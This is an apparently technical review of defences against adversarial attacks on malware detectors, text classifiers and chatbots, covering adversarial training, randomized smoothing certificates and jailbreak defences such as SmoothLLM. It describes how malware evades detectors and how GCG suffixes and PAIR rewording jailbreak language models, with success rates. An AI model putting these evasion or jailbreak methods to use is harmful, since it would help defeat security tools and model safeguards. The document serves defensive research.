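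Program-level training on new malware cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% with almost no loss of ordinary detection. Adding altered old malware lowered it to 3.2%, but the detection rate for unaltered malware fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the threshold. The detector also took 76.8 times as long to train as the undefended model, and nearly all the extra time went on altering the old programs. A company could probably spare 18 hours of computing a month, so the loss of detection is the more serious problem.

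Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that each MalGuise change is specific to one program and teaches the model little about other programs. Their training set may also have contributed, because it replaced the original malware with only those altered files that had got past the undefended detector. Training on both altered and original files might have reduced detection less.

A low attack success rate can hide this cost, because it counts only malware that the detector catches to begin with. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 new malicious programs and alters every one that the detector would catch. The table's averages give these rough results:

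| Training | Caught before alteration | Still caught after the program attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 703 | 612 |
| Pixels, 2/255, old and new files | 666 | 574 |
| Programs, new malware | 700 | 664 |
| Programs, old and new malware | 313 | 303 |

The program attack succeeds least often against a configuration that catches less than half as much malware as the undefended detector. A detector with pixel-level training also catches slightly less malware than one with no defence. Both comparisons assume that the attack's success rates apply to all the malware a detector catches, although the researchers measured those rates only on the shared files.

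### Dense pixel changes and sparse program changes

PGD makes dense changes, shifting nearly every pixel by a small amount. Li, Akil and Bertino describe MalGuise's changes as sparse, because the changes alter a few places in the program and leave most of the image unchanged.

A small change to every pixel and a large change to a few pixels can have nearly the same L2 norm and still need different defences. In a 56-by-56-pixel image, changing every pixel by 8 gives an L2 norm of 448, and changing only 20 pixels by 100 gives 447. An L-infinity limit of 8 allows the first change but excludes the second, because each of the 20 pixels changes by more than twelve times the limit.

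Neither kind of training reliably protected against the other attack. The program-trained models failed against every pixel attack. The program attack succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six pixel-trained models, compared with 12.9% against the undefended detector. These differences mean little because the results varied widely from month to month, with standard deviations of about 7 to 14 points for these models.

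Robustness can also fail to transfer between kinds of change to ordinary images, as Tramèr and Boneh's tests showed. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) traces the failure of a quick method of training against sparse changes mainly to altering the wrong pixels, rather than altering them by the wrong amount. In malware detection, however, Lucas and colleagues found that training a detector that reads raw bytes on some kinds of program change could help against others.

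MalGuise's changes may also be less sparse than the description suggests. If the detector resizes files as *LFreeDA* describes, a file that grows by 5% must still fit into 56 rows, so its original contents shrink to about 53 rows and most of them move slightly.

### Which failure matters more

When a detector trained on programs misses a PGD example, the altered image may not correspond to any working program. To shift every pixel, an attacker would have to change bytes throughout the file, including its instructions and the header Windows uses to load it. Benkraouda, Qian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attacks on Visualization-Based Malware Detection* that changing pixels directly doesn't guarantee that the program still runs.

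The pixel-trained detector's failure against MalGuise is more serious than complete failure against PGD, because MalGuise produces files that an attacker could send. Failing against PGD is still a concern, because it shows that small changes to the input can easily change the model's output. A better program-level attack might exploit some of the same weakness.

The undefended detector's 12.9% is weak evidence that it resists altered programs in general. PGD used full access to the network, while MalGuise used only the detector's score and a limited number of tries. The gap between 100% and 12.9% reflects this difference in access as well as the kind of change. An attacker who could see inside the network and alter working programs might do much better than MalGuise.

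On the same test malware, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that takes raw bytes as input, so it is not a weak attack. Li, Akil and Bertino credit their detector's resistance to the monthly adaptation and to ResNet-18, which tends to ignore small local changes. But MalConv uses neither and also takes a different input, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the resistance. Shrinking the image may also help, because it blends a short run of altered bytes with hundreds of others.

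Reading programs as images does not in itself protect a detector. Benkraouda and colleagues changed malware by adding instructions that have no effect, and it evaded another image-based detector 98% of the time.

### Training on both kinds of change

*Q-MALDetect* (El Maouaki, Izen and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on both kinds of change, which Li, Akil and Bertino never did. The model detects Linux malware by combining an image network with a simulated quantum circuit. It turns the first 50,176 bytes of each file into an image, one byte per pixel, without shrinking it. Adding even a few instructions near the beginning of a file shifts all the later bytes, which can change most of the image. Whether a program-level change is sparse therefore depends partly on how the detector converts files into images.

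Combined training reduced PGD's success rate from 52.3% to 5.7% and that of added instructions from 32.9% to 9.0%, so a detector can evidently become more robust to both kinds of change at once. But the test used only 100 malicious files, and El Maouaki and colleagues did not report how the training affected false alarms. They also tried a network that cleans up the image before classification. It cut PGD's success rate to 27.3% but raised that of added instructions to 39.7%, so a defender who tested only pixel changes would have wrongly concluded that the network was a useful defence.

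Li, Akil and Bertino propose running two detectors, one trained on altered pixels and the other on altered programs, and raising an alarm if either finds malware, so an attacker would have to evade both. But if each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, the pair could flag up to 2%. A defender would be accepting those extra false alarms to add a pixel-trained detector that, in these tests, did not reliably protect against altered programs.

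## Randomized smoothing moved from image noise to deleted bytes

Researchers can test adversarial training only against attacks they think of, whereas randomized smoothing gives a certificate that also covers unforeseen attacks. On images, it adds random noise to the pixels. Bytes and words have no equivalent of a little noise, so researchers use random deletions and random synonyms instead. Most of the resulting certificates are sound, but on malware they cover far smaller changes than attackers can make.

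### The smoothing theorem for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard theorem in 2019, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, restate it before adapting it to text. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on images with random noise added.
2. To classify a new image, make many copies and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy.
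3. Run the base classifier on all the copies and answer with the most common class.
4. Use the share of copies in the most common class, p_A, and in the runner-up, p_B, to calculate the certified radius R.

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

No change with an L2 norm below R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 in 90% of cases.

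If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use up this distance by changing one value by 163 of its 255 steps, or by changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 steps each.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier except its two shares, so its guarantee must hold for the worst classifier with those shares. With two classes, the worst classifier's boundary is a plane perpendicular to the attacker's change. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the plane is 1.28σ from the image, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the plane, where the vote is tied.

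Nobody can compute the two shares exactly, so the defender estimates them from a sample and uses cautious bounds. The certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. By 2023, the best smoothed classifiers could certify correct answers on 71% of ImageNet test images against L2 changes of up to 127/255, about half the range of a pixel value.

### Deletion in place of noise

The numeric noise added to images does not suit bytes. Adding 0.1 to the byte 100 gives 100.1, which is not a byte, and rounding turns it back into 100, so the noise has no effect. Larger noise might produce 101, which can stand for a different instruction. Words have the same problem, since a word's number in a dictionary is unrelated to its meaning. The L2 norm is also unsuitable for sequences, so Rosenberg and colleagues left smoothing out of their comparison of defences for program traces.

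*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) keeps the voting but deletes bytes instead of adding noise. It removes each byte of a file independently with probability p, classifies what is left, and repeats this many times. The certificate covers altered files within a certain edit distance of the original.

Suppose an attacker overwrites r bytes. In some of the random copies, all r of those positions disappear, which happens with probability pʳ. What remains then comes entirely from bytes the attacker didn't touch, so the base classifier responds to these copies just as it would have done before the attack. Let μ be the share of copies classified as malware before the attack and μ′ the share afterwards:

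$$\mu = p^r a + (1-p^r)\,b, \qquad \mu' = p^r a + (1-p^r)\,b'$$

Here a is the share of "malware" answers among copies that lost all r positions, which is the same for both files. The shares among the remaining copies are b and b′. The score therefore falls by (1 − pʳ)(b − b′), which is at most 1 − pʳ. If p is 0.9 and the attacker changes two bytes, both are deleted from 81% of the copies, so the score can fall by at most 0.19.

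The theorem in *RS-Del* gives the same lower bound, μ − 1 + pʳ. Under a majority vote, the verdict is safe as long as this is at least one half, so the certified radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5-\mu)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

With p = 0.995 and a score of 0.98, this is ln 0.52 divided by ln 0.995, which rounds down to 130 edits. After 130 edits the score is still at least 0.501, but after 131 it could fall to 0.499.

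Deletion also protects against bytes that the attacker adds or removes. If all the added bytes are deleted, the original file remains, with random bytes missing. For a mix of edits, the proof compares the original and edited files with the longest sequence of bytes they share in the same order. Overwriting is the worst case, because it removes an original byte and adds a new one. In the example above, the bounds in *RS-Del* would certify 134 edits against an attacker who can only add bytes and 642 against one who can only remove them, but only 130 against one who can mix additions, removals and overwrites.

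The proof differs from the one for images because Huang and colleagues could not identify the worst possible base classifier. The set of files within a given edit distance has too complicated a shape, so they used a bound that might be too cautious. The bound seems to lose little in practice, since for overwritten bytes their method certified more than an earlier masking method whose bound cannot be improved.

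### Accuracy and certified size on malware

Huang and colleagues applied the method to MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes. Their main collection, Sleipnir2, contained malware from a public archive and harmless programs from a freshly set-up Windows computer. The table shows how the results changed with the deletion rate. The last column gives the largest radius the formula allows, which is reached only when every copy gets the same answer.

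| Bytes deleted | Accuracy, unaltered files | Median certified radius (bytes) | Largest possible radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the detector reached a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that it classified 91% of the test files correctly with a certificate of at least 128 bytes. The median radius is almost at its maximum in every row, so a more confident detector would barely increase it. To certify more bytes, the defender has to delete more, but accuracy falls sharply above a 99.5% deletion rate.

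A detector can work even when each copy of a file keeps only one byte in 200. For a one-megabyte file, each copy still contains about 5,000 bytes, and 1,000 copies together include nearly the whole file. Huang and colleagues suggest that some useful signals survive deletion, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs. An attacker can change both by adding bytes.

The method reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, a collection drawn from two weeks of submissions to the scanning service VirusTotal. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1% when the method deleted 97% of the bytes, and to 86.9% at 99%. The certificates at those rates cannot exceed 22 and 68 bytes respectively, so the 91% result at 128 bytes applies only to the easier collection.

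Smoothing also takes time. An unoptimised version needed about nine seconds to prepare 1,000 copies of a one-megabyte file, although the detector then classified them all in a fraction of a second.

Few attackers want a harmless program to look malicious, so a defender can adjust the method to accept smaller certificates for harmless files in exchange for larger ones for malware. In one test, the smoothed detector raised an alarm if just 5% of the copies looked malicious, while a stricter base classifier kept false alarms at 0.5%. The median certificate rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malware and fell from 137 to 10 bytes for harmless files, while the share of missed malware barely changed.

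A defender can also delete whole instructions instead of single bytes. At the same 99.5% rate, the median certificate was 137 instructions, and accuracy was 96.8%. Each instruction may contain several bytes, so this certificate can cover a larger change.

### What 128 bytes cover

Huang and colleagues ran a commercial set of YARA rules, which identify malware by telltale patterns, on a sample of files from VTFeed. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so an attacker could escape most of those rules by editing fewer bytes than the certificate allows.

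The successful attacks against neural detectors, however, are much larger. Huang and colleagues tested published attacks that keep the program working, and adapted the gradient-based ones to target the smoothed detector. The table gives the attack success rate without and with smoothing. The deletion rate was 97%, so no certificate exceeded 22 bytes.

| Change to the program | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2, without → with | VTFeed, without → with |
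|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields that don't affect how it runs | 17 bytes | 0.6% → 0% | 1.0% → 0% |
| Unused bytes in an old part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Code moved to another part of the file | 17.2 KB | 73.8% → 56.7% | 94.1% → 74.5% |
| Unused bytes overwritten | 34.7 KB | 57.9% → 85.3% | 96.0% → 43.9% |
| Parts of harmless programs appended | 2.1 MB | 99.2% → 54.1% | 76.2% → 100% |

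Only two of the five attacks changed few enough bytes for a 128-byte certificate to cover, and they almost never worked, even on the undefended detector. The other three changed thousands or millions of bytes, and no certificate applies to changes of that size. Smoothing often reduced their success, but it made one attack more successful on each collection. Smoothing did better against files prepared to evade the undefended detector. Nearly all of these failed against the smoothed detector, except those with appended material from harmless programs, which succeeded at least 99.6% of the time.

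Deleting more bytes can't close this gap. The largest certified radius is roughly 0.69 divided by the share of bytes kept. To certify 5,000 edits, a defender could keep only 0.014% of the file, or about 139 bytes of a one-megabyte program. Certifying 2.1 million edits would leave less than one byte of that program on average.

Huang and colleagues argue that edit distance is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort because many attacks make one small change after another. But an attacker who can append whole sections from other programs may be able to add a million bytes as easily as a thousand. A guarantee against additions of any length needs a different approach, such as a monotonic detector.

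The certificate also covers more files than necessary. For a 10 KB file, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ altered files, most of which would presumably not run. The defender gives up accuracy to protect against files no attacker would send, although Huang and colleagues regard the extra coverage as harmless because it only makes the guarantee stronger than it needs to be.

### Patches and appended bytes

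Another image defence assumes that an attacker can change one patch of a picture in any way, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. The defence classifies many small parts of the picture separately and takes a vote. A patch can affect only the votes of the parts it touches, so a large enough majority is safe whatever the patch contains. Levine and Feizi's 2020 version uses every part instead of a random sample, which makes the guarantee certain.

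Saha, Wang and colleagues adapted this to MalConv in *DRSM* (2023). Their detector splits a file into fixed-size chunks, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. Suppose it splits a million-byte file into 100 chunks of 10,000 bytes and classifies 70 as malicious. An attacker has to change at least 20 votes to stop "malware" from winning. A stretch of 180,000 consecutive bytes touches at most 19 chunks, so overwriting any one such stretch can't change the verdict.

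That is over a thousand times the size of the deletion certificate, but it holds only if the changes are all in one place. An attacker who altered 21 bytes, each in a different malicious-looking chunk, might reverse the vote. Inserting one byte at the start would shift the contents of every chunk. Huang and colleagues object that research on malware evasion seldom assumes an attacker limited to one patch, and that many published attacks easily violate this assumption.

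The same voting scheme can tolerate much appended material, because appending leaves the original chunks unchanged. If empty chunks have no vote, the attacker in this example could append 39 harmless-looking chunks (390,000 bytes) and "malware" would still win by 70 to 69. But the attack that appended 2.1 MB could outvote the original file.

In 2023, Gibert, Zizzo and Le published a robustness certificate against both patches and appended bytes, based on hiding random parts of the file. A 2024 method from the same group handles more general changes to malware but gives no certificate, according to the comparison in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026).

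### Random synonyms in text

Smoothing for text began with word substitutions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) assumes that an attacker can replace any number of words, but only with synonyms from a fixed table. Two words count as synonyms if their vectors are similar enough after an adjustment that moves opposites such as "good" and "bad" apart.

The defence randomly replaces every word in the text with one from a larger set of related words, usually up to 100. It classifies many such versions and takes a vote. If "superb" and "terrific" have nearly the same set of replacements, the random versions look nearly the same whichever word the attacker used.

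For each word, let q be the smallest share of its set that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. If the attacker changes R words, the score of any class can shift by at most

$$1 - \prod_{j=1}^{R} q_j$$

This has the same form as the limit for deleted bytes, except that the product replaces pʳ, the probability that the random changes hide the attacker's changes. If two words can change and their overlaps are 0.9 and 0.95, the limit is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. The leading class can lose that much while the runner-up gains as much, so the prediction is safe if the lead is greater than 0.29.

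A review may contain 200 words, and the attacker may change all of them. If every overlap were 0.99, the product would be only 0.13, too low for a useful certificate. The method works because many overlaps are exactly 1. When a chain of synonyms links fewer than 100 words, they all share the same replacement set, so the random replacement is drawn in the same way whichever of them the attacker chose.

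Ye and colleagues certified correct answers on 87.35% of IMDB film reviews with BERT as the base classifier. The TextFooler attack reduced undefended BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. With a simpler network, the method certified only 24.92% of Amazon reviews, compared with 14.00% for the best earlier method.

For images, this would be like a certificate that held even if an attacker changed every pixel. It is possible because the table restricts the changes so tightly. A single misspelling or inserted word puts the text outside the guarantee. The table also relies on distances between word vectors, a measure of meaning that human readers have often found unreliable.

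Zhang and colleagues tried to cover reordered, inserted and deleted words as well. *Text-CRS* represents a text as a list of word vectors and a record of their order. It shuffles the order at random to protect against reordering. For insertions, it also adds Gaussian noise to the vectors, so the image theorem applies almost unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7%.

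But those certificates don't cover ordinary insertions and deletions. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) calculated in *CERT-ED* how much reordering a single deletion requires. In a text of 100 words, deleting the first word moves the other 99 forward by one place each and the empty slot 99 places to the end, a total of 198. *Text-CRS* can certify a total of at most 100 for a text of this length, so it might cover a deletion near the end but not one near the beginning. For texts of more than two words, it can't guarantee the answer against even one deletion at an arbitrary place. The insertion certificate has the same weakness, and its limit on changes to the vectors is also too small to cover an arbitrary new word.

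### Deleted words

*CERT-ED* applies the deletion method to words and extends it to more than two classes. The table shows the deletion rate Huang and colleagues selected for each collection and the median number of word edits certified at that rate.

| Texts | Average length (words) | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, smoothed | Words deleted | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
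| News topics (AG News) | 38 | 94.8% | 93.3% | 80% | 2 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.5% | 88.3% | 90% | 2 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 90% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.2% | 98.3% | 90% | 6 |
| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.2% | 92.1% | 95% | 8 |

The certificate for spam emails was three times as large as the one for film reviews, although the two kinds of text are about equally long and the method deleted the same share of words from each. Signs of spam tend to occur throughout an email, whereas the verdict of a review can depend on a few words. Accuracy also fell most on film reviews, and Huang and colleagues think this may be because a single word such as "not" matters more in them. The importance of single words also makes the guarantee less suitable for reviews, because two edits to a short review can reverse the correct answer.

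The smoothed models also resisted attacks that no certificate covered. With 90% of words deleted, robust accuracy against TextFooler rose from 8.0% to 54.0% on film reviews and from 22.1% to 56.1% on news topics. Some of the other results are less reliable, because the tests counted an attack as a failure if it took more than ten minutes, and smoothing makes every query slower. On satirical news, every attempt to attack the smoothed models with CLARE, which can insert words, timed out.

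A fixed deletion rate is a poor compromise when texts vary in length. Deleting 90% of a 460-word review leaves 46 words, but the same rate leaves only four or five words of a short one. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore made the rate depend on the length |x|:

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

For long texts, this keeps about k words on average, regardless of length. If k is 23 and the minimum deletion rate is 90%, the method deletes 95% of a 460-word review. For texts under 230 words, the rate stays at 90%, because a lower rate could reduce the certificate to zero. The proof is harder than before because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. Computing the new bound therefore requires checking every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the certified size.

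Across four collections, *AdaptDel* and a version with further tuning increased the average certified radius by more than 50% and reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by no more than two percentage points compared with earlier smoothing methods. The paper also reports that the certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more altered texts. This corresponds to only four or five more edited words, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million.

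Huang and colleagues did not test the new method on malware, where file lengths vary much more. Researchers have since also applied smoothing to chatbot prompts, randomly changing characters or words in the user's request.

### Noise on groups of features

Giri and colleagues returned to Gaussian noise in April 2026 by smoothing the numbers extracted from a program instead of its bytes. Their detector divides the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50. For each random copy, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.3) to 10% of the features in the remaining groups. An ensemble of decision trees classifies 50 copies, and the detector returns the majority label.

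To calculate a certificate, Giri and colleagues take a cautious lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning verdict and put it into the formula used for images, R = σΦ⁻¹(p). In their example, 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, the lower bound is 0.78, and the radius is 0.23. They claim that no change to the features with an L2 norm below 0.23 can alter the verdict.

The image formula doesn't apply to this kind of noise, because the theorem requires noise on every number, and here most of the features in any copy are either zero or unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a detector reports malware whenever one particular feature is at least 5, and a file has exactly 5.

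| What happens to the feature | Share of copies | "Malware" answers at 5 | "Malware" answers at 4.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Left unchanged | 72% | 72% | 0% |
| Noise added | 8% | 4% | about 4% |
| Total | 100% | 76% | about 4% |

With a share of 76%, the formula gives a radius of about 0.21, but a change of only 0.01 reverses the verdict. Decision trees contain many such sharp thresholds, so the problem isn't limited to artificial cases. Giri and colleagues also search for the largest suitable noise level for each file, whereas the theorem assumes that the original and altered inputs get the same noise. Randomness that depends on the input needs a separate proof, as *AdaptDel* illustrates.

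The experiments give little evidence about real attacks either. Giri and colleagues altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions while preserving its function. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of these files, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The difference was large only when the researchers added artificial noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, the undefended detector caught 84.14% of the altered malware and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed detector had trained on similar noise. The noise was also random, so the experiment didn't test how well the detectors withstand an attacker looking for their weak points.

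Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a valid guarantee on features could still protect against altered programs, but the defender would need to know how much a real edit can change the features.

For some features this is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector uses only the share of a file's bytes that take each value. Adding 10,000 bytes to a program of a million bytes moves these 256 shares by an L2 distance of at most 0.014, whatever the new bytes are and wherever they go. A valid radius of 0.014 would therefore cover an edit nearly 80 times as large as 128 bytes, provided the detector still worked with enough noise added to such small numbers. But if the detector also used the file's unscaled size in bytes, the same edit would move that feature by 10,000. Even a single added byte would move it by 1, more than four times the radius in Giri and colleagues' example.

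## Randomized smoothing applied to jailbreak prompts

An image classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so its answers on many noisy copies of an image are easy to count. But a chatbot given ten altered copies of one prompt will usually write ten differently worded replies. Smoothing defences against jailbreaks therefore judge each reply on a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is harmful, and take a vote. They may then return one of the replies on the winning side. Because that reply responds to an altered prompt, the alterations have to leave the user's question readable. These defences use an existing language model without retraining it, whereas image classifiers can be trained on noisy images.

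### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on a weakness in one kind of jailbreak. In these attacks, of which GCG is the standard example, an automatic search finds a nonsensical suffix that makes a model comply when it is added to the end of a harmful request. These suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2, two open chatbots. When the researchers replaced a random 10% of each suffix's characters, the success rate fell below 1%.

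SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defence:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, typically ten.
2. Alter a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy, by inserting random characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous block. The defence alters the whole prompt, because it doesn't know whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
3. Let the model answer every copy.
4. Judge whether each answer is harmful.
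5. Take a majority vote and return a random answer from the winning side. A tie counts as harmless.

If seven copies get a refusal and three get a harmful answer, the user sees one of the refusals. The table shows attack success rates as percentages, with ten copies and 5% of the characters altered. PAIR is the attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, SmoothLLM | PAIR, no defence | PAIR, SmoothLLM |
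|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 1 | 82 | 47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 1 | 76 | 12 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 25 |

A simple filter that rejects improbable text stopped the GCG suffixes as well as SmoothLLM did, but on Vicuna it let through 81% of PAIR's reworded requests. SmoothLLM did better on these, but still let through about half on Vicuna and a quarter on GPT-4. Robey and colleagues claimed the state of the art in the preprint, but only "improved robustness" in the 2025 journal version.

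The alterations also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. With twenty copies and 5% of the characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% when the defence replaced a block of characters, and to 64.3% when it replaced scattered ones. Replacing blocks reduces accuracy less but also protects less. With only two copies and 10% of the characters altered, GCG attacks on Vicuna succeeded 39.8% of the time against block replacement, compared with 13.9% against scattered replacement.

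When 20% of a prompt's characters were altered, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols. The judge checked only for refusal phrases, so it counted such replies as successful jailbreaks.

Robey and colleagues suggest answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak, so that ordinary users don't get answers to altered prompts. As described, this would undo the defence, because a suffix that fails on every altered copy also produces a vote of "no jailbreak", and the model would then give a harmful answer to the original prompt. They report GCG success rates of at most 2% with this change, so the version they tested probably differed from the description.

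The SmoothLLM paper also reports an adaptive attack, which did no better than ordinary GCG. This is weak evidence of robustness, because SmoothLLM has no gradient for GCG to follow and the attack had to target a stand-in. SmoothLLM alters characters, while the stand-in altered tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Missing gradients had also made several image defences look stronger than they were.

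### How the guarantee depends on k

Robey and colleagues give a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM blocks a suffix. It assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and the defence replaces r characters in each copy. One copy disarms the attack unless fewer than k replacements fall within the suffix, so the probability that it does is

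$$\alpha = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{\binom{s}{i}\binom{m-s}{r-i}}{\binom{m}{r}}$$

The vote fails only if fewer than half of the N copies disarm the attack:

$$P(\text{blocked}) = 1-\sum_{j<N/2}\binom{N}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

The first formula leaves out the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The version in the SmoothLLM paper also contains a printing error, which Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) avoid in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*.

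For a prompt of 200 characters, half of them in the suffix, and ten copies, the formulas give these probabilities:

| k | One copy, 5% altered | Vote, 5% altered | One copy, 10% altered | Vote, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 62.6% | 87.4% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 5.0% | under 0.01% | 88.1% | over 99.9% |

When the defence alters 5% of the characters, it replaces ten in each copy, about five of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the attack, it fails in most copies, and the vote raises the chance of blocking it from 63% to 87%. If eight changes are needed, the attack still works in most copies, and the vote lowers the chance of blocking it. Altering 10% of the characters fixes this, but it does more harm to the answers to ordinary questions.

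A defender can't tell from a prompt how many characters must change before the attack fails (k), and an attacker has an incentive to look for a suffix with a high k. The certificates for images and deleted bytes don't depend on any assumption about how fragile an attack is.

Attacks that reword the request don't fit the assumption. PAIR might present a request for hacking software as a task for a company's security team, and a model can still follow that story with a typing error in every line. Random changes to characters damage a fluent jailbreak and a harmless prompt about equally, because both are ordinary prose. Garbling the text enough to hide the story would therefore make harmless prompts unreadable too.

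### A probabilistic version of the assumption

Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how quickly attacks fail on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate tapered off instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with i scattered replacements, it was roughly

$$\text{success}(i)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i}+0.013$$

That is 21% after one change and 4.4% after six, and it never falls below 1.3%. When the replacements formed a block, about 9.7% of attacks still worked after ten changes.

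They therefore call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k of the suffix's characters are changed. This multiplies the formula for α by 1 − ε and turns it into a lower bound. In their example, the defender accepts an ε of 5%, which the curve reaches at k = 6. With 100 of the prompt's 240 characters in the suffix and 10% of characters altered, α is at least 0.93. They suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of blocking the attack, though their formula gives 99.5% with two.

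That figure is too optimistic, because the curve is an average over many suffixes, while the formula applies ε to each suffix separately. Suppose that 95 of 100 suffixes always fail after six changes and the other five always work. The average success rate is 5%, and the defence would block about 95% of attacks however many copies it used.

PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher, so a defender has to assume a larger k or accept a larger ε. The defender also has to measure both again for every model and kind of attack. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt to the defence, so their result only predicts performance against attacks that resemble the measured ones. That is useful to a defender but much weaker than a certificate.

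### Disrupting a prompt and then repairing it

Another image method removes the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, May 2026) applies this idea to prompts. The defence randomly alters characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then turns the result back into fluent text by correcting the spelling, translating it, summarising it or a similar operation. The model answers the repaired copies. If most of the answers comply, the user gets an answer to the original question; otherwise the user gets one of the refusals.

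Altering words as well as characters makes sense because GCG and PAIR attacks are vulnerable to different changes. With 10% of the prompt altered and no repair step mentioned, replacing characters cut GCG's success rate from 95% to 3% and PAIR's from 98% to 72%. Replacing words cut GCG's to 17% and PAIR's to 50%.

The main comparison includes SemanticSmooth, which Ji, Hou and colleagues proposed in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024). SemanticSmooth rewords each copy of the prompt without first adding random errors. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on Vicuna and the percentage of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

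| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | – | 80 | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 60 | 52 | 19.8 |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2 | 22 | 28 | 44 | 35.4 |
| Disrupt and rectify, random repair | 3.4 | 36 | 40 | 51 | 30.5 |
| Disrupt and rectify, learned repair | 0 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 36.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 12 | 37 | 19.3 |

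Repairing the text clearly keeps the model more useful to ordinary users. SmoothLLM nearly halved the share of instructions followed, while the new method lowered it by less than two points. However, the new method's lead over SemanticSmooth on PAIR is small. Except in the row for random repair, both methods' results in the table use a small network that chooses an operation for each prompt. This network is trained partly on jailbreaks, so the defence may do worse against attacks unlike those in its training.

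The adaptive test used only PAIR. Lin and colleagues argue that attacks such as GCG can't adapt to their defence because it has no gradient, but attacks that don't need a gradient might still adapt. The models were also small or old, the newest being Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. With ten copies, an answer took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds without the defence.

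The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about the vote. If each copy gets a refusal with probability α, the defence blocks the attack with a probability of at least 1 − ε whenever

$$\alpha \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\varepsilon}$$

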